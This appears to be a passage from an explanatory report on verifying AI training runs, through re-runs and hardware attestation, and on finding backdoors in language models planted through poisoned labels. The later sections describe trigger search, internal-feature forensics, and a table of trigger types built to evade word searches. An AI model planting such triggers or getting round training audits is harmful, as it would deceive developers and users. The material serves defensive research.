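The software is slow. On 48 GPUs, it processed 217,000 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for an optimised PyTorch version. Computing a hash at every step reduced its speed to 169,000. The researchers could therefore train OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for a similar model, OLMo 2 1B, which does better on benchmarks. A commercial developer is unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown for a leading model.

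Xia and colleagues get exact matches with less overhead by requiring the checker to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and every result matched. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with their method took 13% to 50% longer than normal, depending on the length of the texts.

In a test of the whole system, a checker drew ten steps at random from a run of 100 steps that contained three planted violations. The first seven passed. At the eighth, the log gave the size of the weight change as zero, while the re-run gave 0.085, so the checker rejected the record. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself, because the checker had to load saved states and repeat 34 steps to check eight. Calculations that count only the chosen steps can therefore understate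 how long an audit takes.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can provide evidence about a run without anyone repeating it. They have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or change. When a program starts there, the processor hashes the software and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. This is called attestation. A remote checker uses the manufacturer's records to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the hash with that of the approved software.

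Large models also need GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection to several linked GPUs by encrypting the connections between them. The checker receives one signed report for the main processor's environment and another for the GPUs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a system can cover data and code loaded after the start by signing each file as it arrives.

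In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. It hashes each example as training uses it, so an intruder who replaced or repeated examples on the disk would change the final hash. Training GPT-2 took 0.014% longer when the whole dataset fitted in protected memory and 5.6% longer when the software read it from disk. Fine-tuning three models with about 4 billion to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer. These figures leave out the time added by the protected environment itself, and results might differ on a cluster with thousands of GPUs.

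Attestation covers every step, whereas re-runs usually cover a sample, but the checker has to trust the chip makers and whoever guards the machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that use clues such as timing to find secret keys. As of mid-2025, NVIDIA did not claim that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A state that could get an engineer into the data centre might therefore defeat attestation.

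Developers with older GPUs can combine the two approaches. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system that keeps the model and the checking program in a processor's protected area, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and repeats a random sample of them.

### Accurate records of poisoned training

None of these methods can detect dishonest labels. If the developer in the Zurich experiment had hashed its data before training, the 212 false labels would have been part of the approved file. An exact re-run would have produced the same corrupted reward model, so the record would have passed the check. Attestation would have confirmed that the developer trained the model with the approved software and data.

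Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that was in the dataset from the start. Donaghy and colleagues say that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but it does show the auditor which data could have caused them. The records protect against changes made after the developer commits to its data, so they are much more useful against an intruder or a dishonest employee than against a rater.

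### Searching for an unknown trigger

To find a backdoor that came from poisoned labels, a developer has to examine the data or the model. Trying every possible trigger works only for the shortest ones. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the developer can test 1,000 triggers a second. Testing every single token would take 32 seconds and every pair about 12 days, but every sequence of five tokens would take about a trillion years. For longer triggers, the developer needs clues about where to look.

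*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, to find better search methods. The organisers gave participants several language models with universal jailbreak backdoors, planted through poisoned safety data as in the Zurich experiment, and asked them to find the triggers. They then released the models and datasets so that others could test new methods.

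The participants had an advantage over a developer checking its own model, because they knew that each model had a backdoor and that the trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. This let them tell when they were getting close. A developer doesn't know whether there is a backdoor or what it does, and a search for harmful answers would miss one that made the model recommend a certain company.

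However, a search may succeed without finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Shi and colleagues used to find safety features in a reward model. They compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary text and with translation tasks, which also involve a change of language.

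Some internal features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, as measured by the F1 score, which counts both missed triggers and false alarms. But the researchers used the known triggers to choose the features, so the score doesn't show how often the method would find an unknown backdoor.

Even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if the trigger were rare. Suppose it catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags one normal prompt in 10,000. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the detector will raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one. False alarms also made language models poor auditors in the study of backdoors that grew stronger during reinforcement learning.

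Antoun and colleagues also couldn't reliably repair the model using the features they found. Many of the features that responded to the trigger did not control the behaviour, and switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. A developer could use such features to block suspicious prompts, but the backdoor would remain in the model.

### Backdoors that a word search misses

Many backdoors don't depend on one strange word. The trigger types in the table are based on those described in *Lethe* (2025) and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), but the examples are invented.

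| Trigger | Example | Why it is hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Several words together | "Harbour" and "violin" in the same prompt | Neither word has any effect alone |
| Parts spread over a conversation | One word in each of three messages | Tests with single prompts never complete the trigger |
| A topic | Any question about a certain election | The wording can vary without limit |
| A writing style | An angry or old-fashioned tone | No particular word is responsible |
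| A sentence structure | A request that begins with a conditional clause | The words look completely ordinary |

Attackers can also use a language model to write triggers that fit the surrounding text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* cites a system whose triggers escaped detectors based on GPT models. A developer could respond by testing the model across many topics, styles and conversation lengths, but would still have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

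A developer with good records may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. If a re-run exposes an altered segment, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before that segment and retrain from there. It can do the same after discovering a malicious rater, if it first removes that rater's labels. The amount of retraining depends on how much training came after the poisoned data, so removing a backdoor inserted late in post-training would take much less retraining than removing one from pretraining.
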